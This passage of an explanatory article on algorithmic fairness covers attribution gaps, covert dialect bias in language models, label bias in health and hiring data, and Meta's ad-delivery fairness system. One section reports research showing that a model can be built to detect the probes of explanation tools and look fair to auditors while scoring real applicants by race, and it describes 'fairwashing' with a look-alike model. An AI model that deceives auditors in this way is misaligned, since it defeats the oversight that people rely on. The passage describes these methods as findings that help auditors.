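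The pattern didn't appear everywhere. In mortgage records from 2024, about half of the people had the same decision but different reasoning, with or without an output correction. (The paper's text and tables disagree in places. For the model trained for consistent attributions, the average difference on the mortgage data is 0.26 in the text and 0.159 in the table.)

Even the 68% for the uncorrected model is hard to interpret. The Adult Income matching used capital gains and losses, working hours and occupation, but left out education because it could be a proxy for sex. A man with a degree could therefore be matched with a woman without one. A model that gave a degree exactly the same weight for both sexes would still produce different attributions for this pair. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that such differences remain when the matches are imperfect. They also tested an uncorrected model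 on artificial data in which the correct answer depended only on financial features unrelated to group. The model ranked people almost perfectly, but 39% of the sample still counted as hidden bias. They don't state how large a difference in attributions has to be to count.

The last row of the table looks best partly because the researchers trained that model to minimise the difference that the table reports. The result shows that training can make attributions more consistent with only a slight drop in the model's accuracy measures. It doesn't show that the model would look fairer by another measure of its reasons. Adjusting attributions also changes a model's internals indirectly, unlike editing the representations themselves.

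### Do equal results and consistent reasons go together?

Two months earlier, the same researchers had tested this in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*. They trained 140 models, using seven methods on five splits of four datasets, and compared each model's gap in error rates with a measure of how much its attributions depended on group. The correlation was 0.244, so the gap in error rates explained only about 6% of the variation in that measure. The correlation was 0.38 on the German Credit data. On Adult Income and COMPAS, it was close to zero or slightly negative, and not statistically significant.

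A weak correlation could mean that equal results and consistent reasons are largely separate, as the researchers conclude, or that one of the measures is poor. In this study, they explained each person's score twice, comparing the person with the average member of each group who had the same recorded outcome, and then compared the two explanations. Suppose an applicant earns $60,000, and the averages are $50,000 in one group and $55,000 in the other. Even if the model gives every dollar the same weight, income counts for twice as much in the first explanation as in the second, because the applicant is $10,000 above one average and $5,000 above the other. In their May paper, the researchers warn that using separate group averages mixes differences between the groups with differences in how the model treats them, and they use a single reference person for each pair instead.

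The COMPAS result has another problem. Five of the seven methods, including the baseline with no correction, had the same gap of 0.023 and the same F1 score of 0.967. F1 combines the share of actual positives that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. COMPAS itself has an F1 score of about 0.64, based on ProPublica's counts. Rearrest is very hard to predict, so a score of 0.967 suggests that the data included the outcome in some form, which would leave little for a fairness method to correct. The researchers emphasise that the attribution measure varied more than fivefold among models with the same gap, but nearly all of that range comes from their own model, which was trained on the measure and scored 0.034. The other four scored between 0.163 and 0.193.

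### Explanations can be faked

A company that knows an auditor will inspect its model's attributions can also prepare for the inspection. LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods, vary an applicant's features and measure how the score changes. Many of the resulting combinations don't resemble any real person. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can exploit this by building a model that detects these artificial cases. The model scores them on innocuous features, so the explanation looks fair, but scores real applicants by race.

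*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard, describes another form of deception, "fairwashing", in which a company gives the auditor a simpler model that imitates the real one but appears fair. The survey concludes that explanations produced after training can't certify that a model reasons fairly. This also limits what anyone can infer from the results above, although Popoola and Sheppard had no reason to disguise their models.

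An auditor could detect Slack's model from its outputs by testing it on realistic applicants who differ only in race. Attributions are more useful to developers looking for a problem in their own model than to outsiders who need proof that there isn't one.

### Covert bias in language models

A language model can give reasons for its decisions, but fair-sounding reasons are poor evidence that the decisions are fair. Companies train these models to avoid offensive statements, so they usually give acceptable answers to direct questions about racial groups. Researchers have looked for bias by asking less directly.

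Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models texts in African American English and Standard American English without mentioning race. Some texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as two beginning "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". When the researchers asked what the writers were like, the models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "dirty", although they described Black people much more favourably when asked about them directly.

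The difference also appeared in the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 69% of those who used African American English and 62% of those who used Standard American English. When sentencing a murderer to life in prison or death, they chose death in 28% of cases for speakers of African American English and 23% for speakers of Standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about race more positive without removing the bias against the dialect. A test that only swapped the words "Black" and "white" could have missed this bias. These experiments used GPT-4 and earlier models, which companies have since replaced.

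Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test of implicit associations, in which people sort words into pairs, and gave it to eight models that companies had trained to avoid bias. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, they report stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They also asked models to assign two people to two roles. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs. Both tests reveal bias through outputs alone, without access to a model's internals, using questions that a standard fairness test would not include.

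Some later models depart from the old stereotypes. Kevin Webster, in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, cites an experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues in which several leading language models scored female job candidates higher but Black men lower. An's team suspects that developers had corrected the more visible gender bias but left a bias against Black men, the kind of subgroup failure that Kearns and colleagues had warned about. Facchini's start-up tests showed how much a model's bias can change within a year, so these figures should not replace a test of the model an employer is using now.

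### Neutral because it cannot judge

A model can also treat groups equally because it barely distinguishes between individuals. Suppose the bank in the lending example replaces its model with a coin toss that approves half of each group. The approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are then 50% in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. The coin toss fails predictive parity, because 60% of the approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 40% in group B. It would pass that test too if the groups had equal base rates.

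In mid-2025, Webster tested for this in 13 models, using the free versions of eight AI services. He wrote three fictitious résumés, for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention, and asked each model to rate them from 1 to 100. He then changed only the name and email address, using 18 names that suggested a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman, and compared the ratings with those for a résumé without a name.

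Some models were clearly affected by the names. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its rating of the fraud-prevention résumé for every group, by 8 points for white women and by 17 to 24 points for the others. xAI's Grok 3 looked far more neutral. Adding a name from any of the six groups did not change its average ratings for the finance and human resources résumés, and the differences for the third résumé were less than 5 points.

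Webster next sent the models résumés for the wrong jobs. For the human resources job, Grok 3 gave 92 to the human resources candidate, 92 to the fraud-prevention candidate and 89 to the finance candidate, while OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24. Across all three jobs, whether the résumé suited the job explained none of the variation in Grok 3's ratings and 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's.

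Another test suggests that Grok 3 was responding to financial terms, even when they made no sense. Webster wrote two résumés for the finance job, both for candidates who had worked only in the service industry. One was well written. The other used financial terms nonsensically, such as in a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok 3 rated the first 15 and the second 92. A slower version of Mistral's Le Chat rated them 10 and 89.5, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both low ratings.

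Grok 3 could therefore tell some résumés apart, but it seems to have relied on vocabulary rather than relevant experience. Its equal treatment of names is little evidence of whether it would assess real candidates fairly. GPT-4o recognised unsuitable candidates, and its average ratings for the finance and human resources résumés changed by less than 2 points with any group of names, so a model can treat names neutrally without failing in this way. However, it rated named candidates for the fraud-prevention job 3 to 5 points lower. The study covers only three office jobs and one prompt, and the companies have since released newer models.

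Webster recommends that employers test a tool's competence along with its bias. They can do this without access to the tool's internals, by submitting mismatched résumés and looking at the ratings.

Tests of a model's reasons need the same safeguard. Popoola and Sheppard trained a model on German Credit for accuracy and consistent attributions, but not for equal error rates, and found that the equalised-odds gap still fell to zero. They took this as a sign that consistent reasoning naturally promotes equal results. However, the model's F1 score was 0.8235, the same score a model would get by approving everyone. Because 70% of borrowers in the dataset are good risks, such a model would approve all the good risks, and 70% of its approvals would be correct. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.8235, and it would have no gap in error rates. The match suggests that the model may have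 achieved equality by approving every applicant.

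## What if the model is trained to predict the wrong thing?

Error rates compare a model's decisions with recorded outcomes, so a fault in the records carries over into any fairness test that uses them. In the lending example, the bank lowered group B's threshold until it approved 347 of the group's 400 recorded repayers. The true positive rate was then 87% in both groups.

Suppose the bank records anyone who falls 30 days behind as a defaulter. In group B, 100 people with irregular wages fall behind once but later repay in full. The bank counts them among the 600 defaulters, and the model has learned to treat applicants like them as bad risks. It approves 22% of these 100 people, the same share as for the other recorded defaulters.

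| Group B | People | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Repay, and recorded as repaying | 400 | 347 (87%) |
| Repay, but recorded as defaulting | 100 | 22 (22%) |
| All who really repay | 500 | 369 (74%) |

An auditor who works from the bank's records will divide 347 by 400, get 87%, and report no gap. But a creditworthy applicant from group B actually has a 26% risk of being refused, twice the risk in group A.

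Researchers call this label bias: error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. Equal errors distort the comparison much less. Suppose the bank also misrecorded a fifth of the real repayers in group A as defaulters, and approved 20% of those, the same rate as for A's other recorded defaulters. The real approval rate for A's repayers would then be 73%. The bank would be turning away more good borrowers than it realised, but it would be right that the two groups fared about equally.

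Label bias can also lead a model to score two nearly identical people differently. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives the size of this effect for a simple case. Suppose reviewers rate every man b points too high and every woman b points too low, and a model predicts their ratings as well as its information allows. Now take two versions of the same application, one with signs that the applicant is a man and one with signs that she is a woman. On average, the model's scores for them differ by

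gap under fair ratings + 2b × (π_man − π_woman)

where each π is the probability that the applicant is a man, judging from that version. If b is 5 and the change raises this probability from 20% to 90%, label bias adds 2 × 5 × 0.7 = 7 points. If nothing in the application hints at gender, it adds nothing. The first term need not be zero, so even a model trained on fair ratings can score the two versions differently.

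The formula implies that biased labels do the most damage when other features act as proxies for group membership. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found a similar pattern in experiments on seven datasets. They deleted members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, switched some of their favourable labels to unfavourable, and made the proxies stronger or weaker. They then tested the models on unaltered records. Deleting people mattered less than researchers usually assume, but biased labels combined with proxies could do much more harm than deletion. They treated the original labels as correct, although one dataset consists of COMPAS arrest records.

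### Costs in place of health needs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the formula it optimised and the patients' later medical records.

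The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care. Cost is a convenient proxy for need because insurance claims record it, and it seems reasonable because sick people generally cost more to treat. However, Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients.

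Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctor, who considered whether they would benefit. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

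*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), a follow-up that uses the same case, notes that the models predicted costs equally well for both races. An auditor checking calibration within groups would have approved the scores if she compared them with costs, but rejected them if she compared them with illness.

The averages for all patients show how the two standards came apart.

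| Average per patient per year | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (percentile) | 52 | 50 |
| Cost of care | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.31 | 4.94 |
| Emergency visits | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more. They also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits, as one would expect of people who have trouble getting routine care.

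Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected, so the algorithm would have appeared to favour them in a check for demographic parity. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme in which Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, the Black share of those selected rose to 46.5%, so the remedy would look far more biased than the original by the same check.

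Equal opportunity would not have helped either if the engineers had counted high-cost patients as the actual positives. They could have adjusted the thresholds until the algorithm found the same share of high-cost patients in each group, but a sick patient who got little treatment would still have counted as a negative.

The more direct remedy is to change the target. The follow-up study concludes that an outcome closer to health needs can reduce the bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites the case as evidence that training on the real target, where records of it exist, can make predictions more accurate and less racially unequal. A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. These missing diagnoses would probably make the algorithm look less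 biased than it was. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at blood tests and blood pressure, which showed more uncontrolled illness among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores.

Whether cost is the wrong target depends on what the hospital wants. An insurer that only wanted to reduce its spending would be right to predict cost, and critics would have to object to its goal instead.

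When the study came out, the researchers were working with the algorithm's developer on the problem, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. To make such faults easier to find, other researchers tested a tool called AEquity in the 2025 follow-up. AEquity compares how well a model can learn a possible target for each group. They used it to choose among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, with data on only 1,024 patients. The tool can only help choose among outcomes that somebody has recorded.

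*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the algorithm would have passed conventional validity checks, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That is true of checks that compare the scores with use of care. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault with an ordinary calibration check by comparing the scores with illness instead.

### Hiring data that only looks fair

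Hospitals can compare costs with records of illness, but employers have no similar records for checking whether their past hiring was fair, because they never see how the people they rejected would have performed. Audit studies can test for discrimination without such records. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in only one characteristic, so any consistent difference in the replies is evidence of discrimination.

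*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier audit study of age discrimination. Researchers in that study sent about 40,000 résumés to 13,371 openings in 11 US cities for jobs in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, but only 14% of equally qualified applicants aged about 50 or 65.

The researchers then trained models to predict these callbacks, as a firm might to automate its hiring. They used a common correction to make the training data fair, deleting randomly chosen older applicants who had received no callback until the callback rates matched. Each model then selected the 16% of test applicants with the highest scores.

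The measure of fairness was the gap in false positive rates, where a false positive is an applicant whom the model selects but who should not get a callback. When employers' actual decisions determined who should get one, one corrected model, a random forest, had a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points higher for older applicants, so it seemed, if anything, to favour them.

The employers' decisions were biased, though, so the researchers repaired the test labels. They used a model to estimate how much each applicant's chance of a callback would change if only their age were different. They then removed callbacks that younger applicants seemed to have received because of their age, and added callbacks for older applicants, until the rates matched. Measured against these repaired labels, the same random forest had a false positive rate 4.2 percentage points higher for younger applicants.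 For a neural network, the gap was 9.5 points, which is the "≈ 10% disparity" in the paper's summary.

Deleting records balanced the totals without correcting any individual decision. The models still learned from weak younger applicants who got callbacks and strong older ones who didn't. When the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data, the random forest favoured older applicants by 3.8 points when measured against the employers' decisions, but disfavoured them by 13.3 points when measured against the repaired labels. In another experiment, they resampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants spoke Spanish, which employers liked, but only 10% of older ones did. The neural network seemed to favour older applicants by 11 points on one set of labels and younger applicants by 27 points on the other.

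The study gives good grounds for equalising the total number of callbacks, because the résumés were designed to be equally good, but weaker grounds for its choice of which callbacks to change. Callbacks were very hard to predict. The random forest ranked a successful applicant above an unsuccessful one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The published procedure also adds callbacks for the older applicants whose chances would have improved least if they had been younger. This contradicts the stated aim of correcting the decisions that age had influenced most, though it may be a misprint. These problems make the size of the hidden gap uncertain.

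Training on repaired labels as well reduced the random forest's gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points. That comparison favours the researchers' method, because they produced the test labels with the same kind of repair. Sariola and colleagues also acknowledge that an audit study can't reveal how good any applicant really is.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Tools such as COMPAS are meant to estimate the risk that someone will commit a crime, but they learn from arrests. An arrest depends on what the person did and on where the police were looking. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did the same. Another study measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the same amount of speeding led to different numbers of tickets in different neighbourhoods.

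Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a feature can make predictions worse when the target is a proxy, although engineers usually assume that an extra feature will either help or make no difference. Suppose two people each have four past arrests. The police make an arrest for one in five offences in the first person's neighbourhood and one in ten in the second's, so a simple estimate from their records is about 20 past offences for the first person and 40 for the second. Luck affects how often someone is caught, so a sensible forecast of future offending would be closer to the average. If the average is 30, the forecast might be 25 offences for the first person and 35 for the second.

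At the same arrest rates, the first person can expect 5 more arrests and the second 3.5. A model that uses their neighbourhoods as an input will correctly give the first person a higher risk of arrest, although the second is likely to commit more crimes. Without that input, the model will give them the same score, which makes it less accurate at predicting arrests but more accurate at predicting crime.

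The researchers prove a general version of this. Suppose a model's predictions change linearly with some feature. If, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse, then leaving the feature out makes the model better at predicting the true outcome. Anyone can calculate how the feature relates to the proxy, but they usually have to assume how it relates to the true outcome, since nobody has a record of every crime. Even with real data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, the researchers had to simulate the crimes, and whether a model should include location depended on how strongly they assumed neighbourhood was related to offending.

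### Testing what a model really predicts

An auditor who has no data on the true outcome can still check whether a model is predicting something it shouldn't. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a four-step statistical test for this. Before running it, the auditor chooses one or more acceptable targets, such as students' grades, and an unacceptable one, such as their race.

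1. For each target, convert the model's scores into the best available probabilities of that target, using a separate set of people.
2. For each person and target, calculate a loss, such as −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened.
3. Compare the losses for the acceptable and unacceptable targets person by person.
4. Pass the model only if its losses are larger for the unacceptable target, by more than chance would explain.

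When a model doesn't pass, it may be predicting the wrong thing, or the sample may be too small to tell, so the result doesn't necessarily mean the model has failed.

Coston applied the test to a model that uses law students' entrance test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable targets were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was compared with these three targets, it had the smallest loss for only 2.4% of students, and the model passed. Race, which the data record only as white or non-white, had the smallest loss for 91% of students, so the model did not pass for race. A version that used adversarial training to remove information about race did not pass either.

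The result for race is less informative than it seems, because 93% of the students in the data were white. If the model's scores were random, the first step would give every student a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median grades. The loss for race would be −ln(0.93) = 0.07 for each white student, while the loss for first-year grades would be −ln(0.5) = 0.69 for everyone. Race would look easier to predict than grades for 93% of students, so even random scores would fail the test. Coston converts the scores separately for each target to avoid distortions from different base rates, but this does not remove the advantage of a target with one very common outcome.

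Other evidence supports the concern about the original model. It scores a randomly chosen white student higher than a randomly chosen non-white student 89% of the time. It scores a student with above-median first-year grades higher than one with below-median grades only 63% of the time. These figures don't depend on how many students are white, although earlier processing had removed many non-white applicants from the data. The case against the adversarially trained version is much weaker because its scores correlate less with race (0.10, down from 0.39 for the original) than with first-year grades (0.16).

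For COMPAS scores, with rearrest as the acceptable target, the test was inconclusive for both race and being under 25. Coston warns that rearrest is itself a questionable proxy for crime, and that a model can pass the test while predicting a poor proxy.

The health-cost algorithm would probably have passed a test of whether its scores were related to race, because the average scores for Black and white patients were only two percentile points apart. Its fault was that it had learned to predict costs instead of illness. To catch this, an auditor would have had to specify cost as the unacceptable target and illness as the acceptable one, and anyone who thought to do that would already suspect the problem.

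### How wrong could the records be?

Auditors who can't correct the labels can use sensitivity analysis to work out how much an error would matter. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for many fairness measures. The user states how much error the labels might contain, and the tool calculates the highest and lowest possible true values of the measure.

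Suppose the bank thinks that up to 100 of group B's recorded defaulters might be repayers. If the model refused all 100, B's real true positive rate would be 347 of 500, or 69%. If it approved all 100, the rate would be 447 of 500, or 89%. Group A's rate is 87%, so the real gap could be anything from 17 points against group B to 3 points in its favour, even though the recorded figures match perfectly.

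Fawkes and colleagues found that small faults in the data often make a fairness measure nearly meaningless. Predictive parity was especially fragile, and demographic parity was the most robust. Errors in recorded repayments can't affect demographic parity because it ignores repayment, but the health-cost case shows that this is a poor reason to choose it. The researchers also examined 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods and judged that 69% of them used a proxy as the label instead of the real outcome.

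The range is only as good as the user's estimate of the error. A bank that was sure it had misrecorded at most 10 people would get a narrow range even if the true number was 100.

### When an output constraint undoes label bias

Faulty labels can make a correction look better than it is, but under some conditions a correction can also undo their effect. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that training with an equal opportunity constraint on biased labels can produce the same model as training on correct ones. In that case, the constraint improves accuracy measured against the correct labels.

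Suppose that of 1,000 people in group B whom the best possible rule would approve, 900 would repay, but the records wrongly list a random half of these repayers as defaulters. The data therefore contain 450 repayers and 550 defaulters, so a learning algorithm that minimises errors measured against these records will refuse all 1,000.

Equal opportunity prevents this. If the algorithm refuses everyone in group B, the true positive rate there is zero, so it must refuse everyone in group A as well. Suppose group A is three times as large, with 3,000 people whom the best rule would approve, of whom 2,700 would repay. Refusing all 3,000 adds a net 2,400 recorded errors in group A and removes only 100 in group B, so the algorithm makes fewer recorded errors by approving the right people in both groups.

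The best rule must also satisfy the constraint on the faulty data, and it does because the errors are random. The 450 repayers whom the records list correctly are a representative sample of all 900, so the rule has the same true positive rate on the records as on the true outcomes.

With label bias alone, the result holds if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is group B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best possible rule, and ν is the share of B's real positives that the records list as negative. In the example, r is 0.25, η is 0.1 and ν is 0.5, which gives 0.575. If group B is no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the condition holds for any ν below 100%. Blum and Stangl also proved a version for data in which some of group B's records are missing as well.

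Equalised odds does not have this property. The best rule approves the 450 people whom the records wrongly list as defaulters, and each counts as a false positive. Group A has no such people, so the groups' false positive rates differ and equalised odds excludes the best rule. Demographic parity also excludes it when some of group B's repayers are missing from the data, because the best rule then approves a smaller share of the remaining records in B than in A. If the labels are wrong but no records are missing, this objection to demographic parity doesn't apply.

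The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The best rule approves the same share of each group and is equally accurate in both, so the groups have equal real base rates.
- Its errors are spread evenly, not concentrated among certain kinds of people.
- The false labels affect only positives in group B, and every such person is equally likely to get one.
- The training data are unlimited.

The bank's misrecorded borrowers violate the third assumption. They all had irregular wages, and the model had learned to refuse people like them. If they had been a random sample of group B's repayers, the model would have approved about 87 of the 100 instead of 22, and the real true positive rate would have been 87%, matching the records. The same correction with the same recorded figures can either remove the bias or hide it, depending on whose records are wrong.

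Nobody can check this from the records alone. The bank sees repayment rates of 60% in group A and 40% in group B, which could reflect misrecorded payments, a real difference in people's ability to repay, or both. Blum and Stangl explain how to estimate ν from such a difference, but the estimate assumes that the real rates are equal. They accept that this isn't always realistic, but point to certain crimes for which research has found similar rates of offending and very different rates of arrest. An audit study can make the groups equal by design, but it can't ensure that an employer's prejudice affects applicants at random.

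Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested a related result with simulated data. They deleted some of group B's positive records, trained a simple model under equalised odds, and measured how often it agreed with the best rule. (Blum and Stangl had proved that equalised odds works for missing records, although not for false labels.)

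| Training examples | Agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

With 3,000 examples, training without any constraint worked better if no more than a fifth of the positive records were missing. The simulation was demanding because even the best rule was wrong 40% of the time, and cleaner data would probably require fewer examples. The researchers also found that when the real base rates differed between the groups, the best rule no longer satisfied equalised odds. The constraint therefore pushed the model away from that rule, and more data would not have solved this problem.

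### How teams choose a target

If a model fails Coston's test even with plenty of data, the advice is to reconsider what the model is trained to predict before adjusting the model. For instance, the bank could count a loan as repaid if the borrower eventually clears the debt. The 100 people with irregular wages would then move to the correct row, and the next fairness test would show the 13-point gap.

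Organisations often train models to predict whatever they already have on record. Coston describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect welfare fraud, which requires proof of intent, but trained its algorithm to predict inaccurate claims, which also include honest mistakes. Investigations later found that the algorithm made more errors for some groups, including some defined by age or disability. St George's, a London medical school, trained an admissions program on its own past decisions, and the program learned to screen out women and ethnic minorities. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a company that wants good employees and so predicts performance reviews, which are often discriminatory.

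Samir Passi and Solon Barocas studied how such choices are made by spending six months with a company's data science team. In their 2019 paper on problem formulation, which Coston draws on, they describe the target as something that participants negotiate and revise during a project. The participants rarely discussed openly whether one version of the problem would be fairer than another.

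## What if the system's goal produces the disparity?

The hospital could have reduced its algorithm's bias by predicting illness instead of costs. Changing what a system predicts doesn't help when it already predicts the right thing accurately and the disparity comes from how it uses the predictions. In that case, the cause is the objective function, the formula whose value the system maximises or minimises. This can happen in online advertising.

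### How an ad auction chooses its audience

When Facebook or Instagram has space to show someone an ad, Meta, which owns both, runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta bid for them. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the winner is the ad with the highest

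total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's text and images.

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a job ad. 3% of men and 2% of women would click on the ad if they saw it, and Meta predicts both rates correctly. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad is worth 3 cents when shown to a man and 2 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 2.5 cents, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. With equal numbers of men and women, no woman sees the ad, even though women are 40% of the people who would click on it.

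The predictions are calibrated for both groups, and there are no faulty labels to correct. An equal opportunity test would still detect the problem, because the ad reaches all the men who would have clicked and none of the women. Real auctions are less extreme because rival bids vary and people of the same sex differ in their interests, but choosing the highest value can still turn a modest difference in interest into a large difference in who sees an ad.

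Prices can have the same effect even if men and women are equally interested. Suppose the job ad is worth 3 cents for everyone, but rival ads are worth 2 cents for men and 4 cents for women. The job ad again reaches only men. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found a milder version of this in *Algorithmic Bias?*, a field test of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They intended the ad to be gender neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. A lack of interest can't explain this, because women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it.

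Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that many advertisers want to reach younger women, which makes showing ads to them more expensive. An algorithm designed to get the most for an advertiser's money will therefore favour men. The researchers found the same pattern on other major platforms.

### Experiments on Facebook

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested the price explanation by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. With very low budgets, men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad. Their share fell below 45% with high budgets, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

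The content of an ad mattered more. Ali and colleagues gave Facebook the same target audience each time, but a bodybuilding ad could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and a cosmetics ad could reach one that was over 90% female. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from location, using North Carolina voter records to build audiences with white voters from some areas and Black voters from others. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for ads for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

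These differences could have come from users' reactions, if Facebook showed each ad to more people like those who had clicked. To check, the researchers took pictures aimed at men or women and made them more than 98% transparent. People saw only a white square, but Facebook's software could still read the picture, and Facebook still delivered the ads to different audiences. So Facebook was probably using the picture itself to predict who would be interested.

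Ali and colleagues can't say whether those predictions were accurate. Better predictions would reduce the disparity if Facebook overestimated men's interest in lumber jobs, but not if its estimate was right. Lambrecht and Tucker's case is clearer evidence against the objective, because women were more interested in the ad and still saw it less often. The Facebook experiments covered only the researchers' own ads, so they don't show how skewed the delivery of job ads is in general.

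In 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. This could not solve the problem, because Ali and colleagues found large disparities even in ads that used no such targeting.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The US government accused Meta of discrimination in both the targeting and the delivery of housing ads. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty and build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here means the difference between the mix of people who could have seen an ad and the mix of people who did.

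VRS starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each person by the number of ads they saw. Suppose 1,000 eligible men saw 100 ads each and 1,000 eligible women saw 150 each. Men then count for 40% of the eligible audience and women for 60%. VRS compares these shares with the shares of the ad's impressions, where an impression is one showing of the ad to one person:

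variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − share of impressions|

If men and women each receive half the impressions, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Moving 10% of the impressions from men to women would reduce it to zero. Meta takes gender from users' profiles but estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

In Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's engineers explain how the system responds. Before a housing ad enters an auction, software decides whether to multiply its bid by a fixed amount:

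total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

In the job-ad example, a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the ad's value for women from 2 cents to 3, enough to beat the rival ad. The engineers chose the upward multiplier so that it would move an ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. The downward multiplier moves an ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

The software receives a numerical summary of the user, learned from data on ad clicks, and the direction of the ad's current imbalance, but not the user's gender or race. During training, it gains a point for each impression that goes to an underserved group and loses one for each that goes to an overserved group. It receives only the total for a batch of impressions, so nobody's group is revealed directly. But it can learn to correct an imbalance only if the summary contains proxies for gender and race. VRS therefore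 depends on the same redundant encodings that make it ineffective to withhold group membership from a lending model.

Timmaraju and colleagues classify VRS as post-processing. The auction still selects the ad with the highest total, and VRS acts to reduce the resulting disparity. The engineers note that their standard resembles equal opportunity if everyone the advertiser targets counts as qualified to see the ad, and demographic parity otherwise.

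In a two-week test on live ads, VRS reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. A version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% for gender and 30% for race. These are relative reductions, so the 76% could mean a fall from 50% of ads to 12%, or from 10% to 2.4%.

In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets it had agreed with Meta. By the end of 2023, among housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the variance had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81% by estimated race. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, reported for Meta that an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, had twice verified that the system met its targets. Meta paid Guidehouse and supplied the totals it used to check the calculations. Guidehouse did not run test ads or receive any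 information about costs.

### What the targets left out

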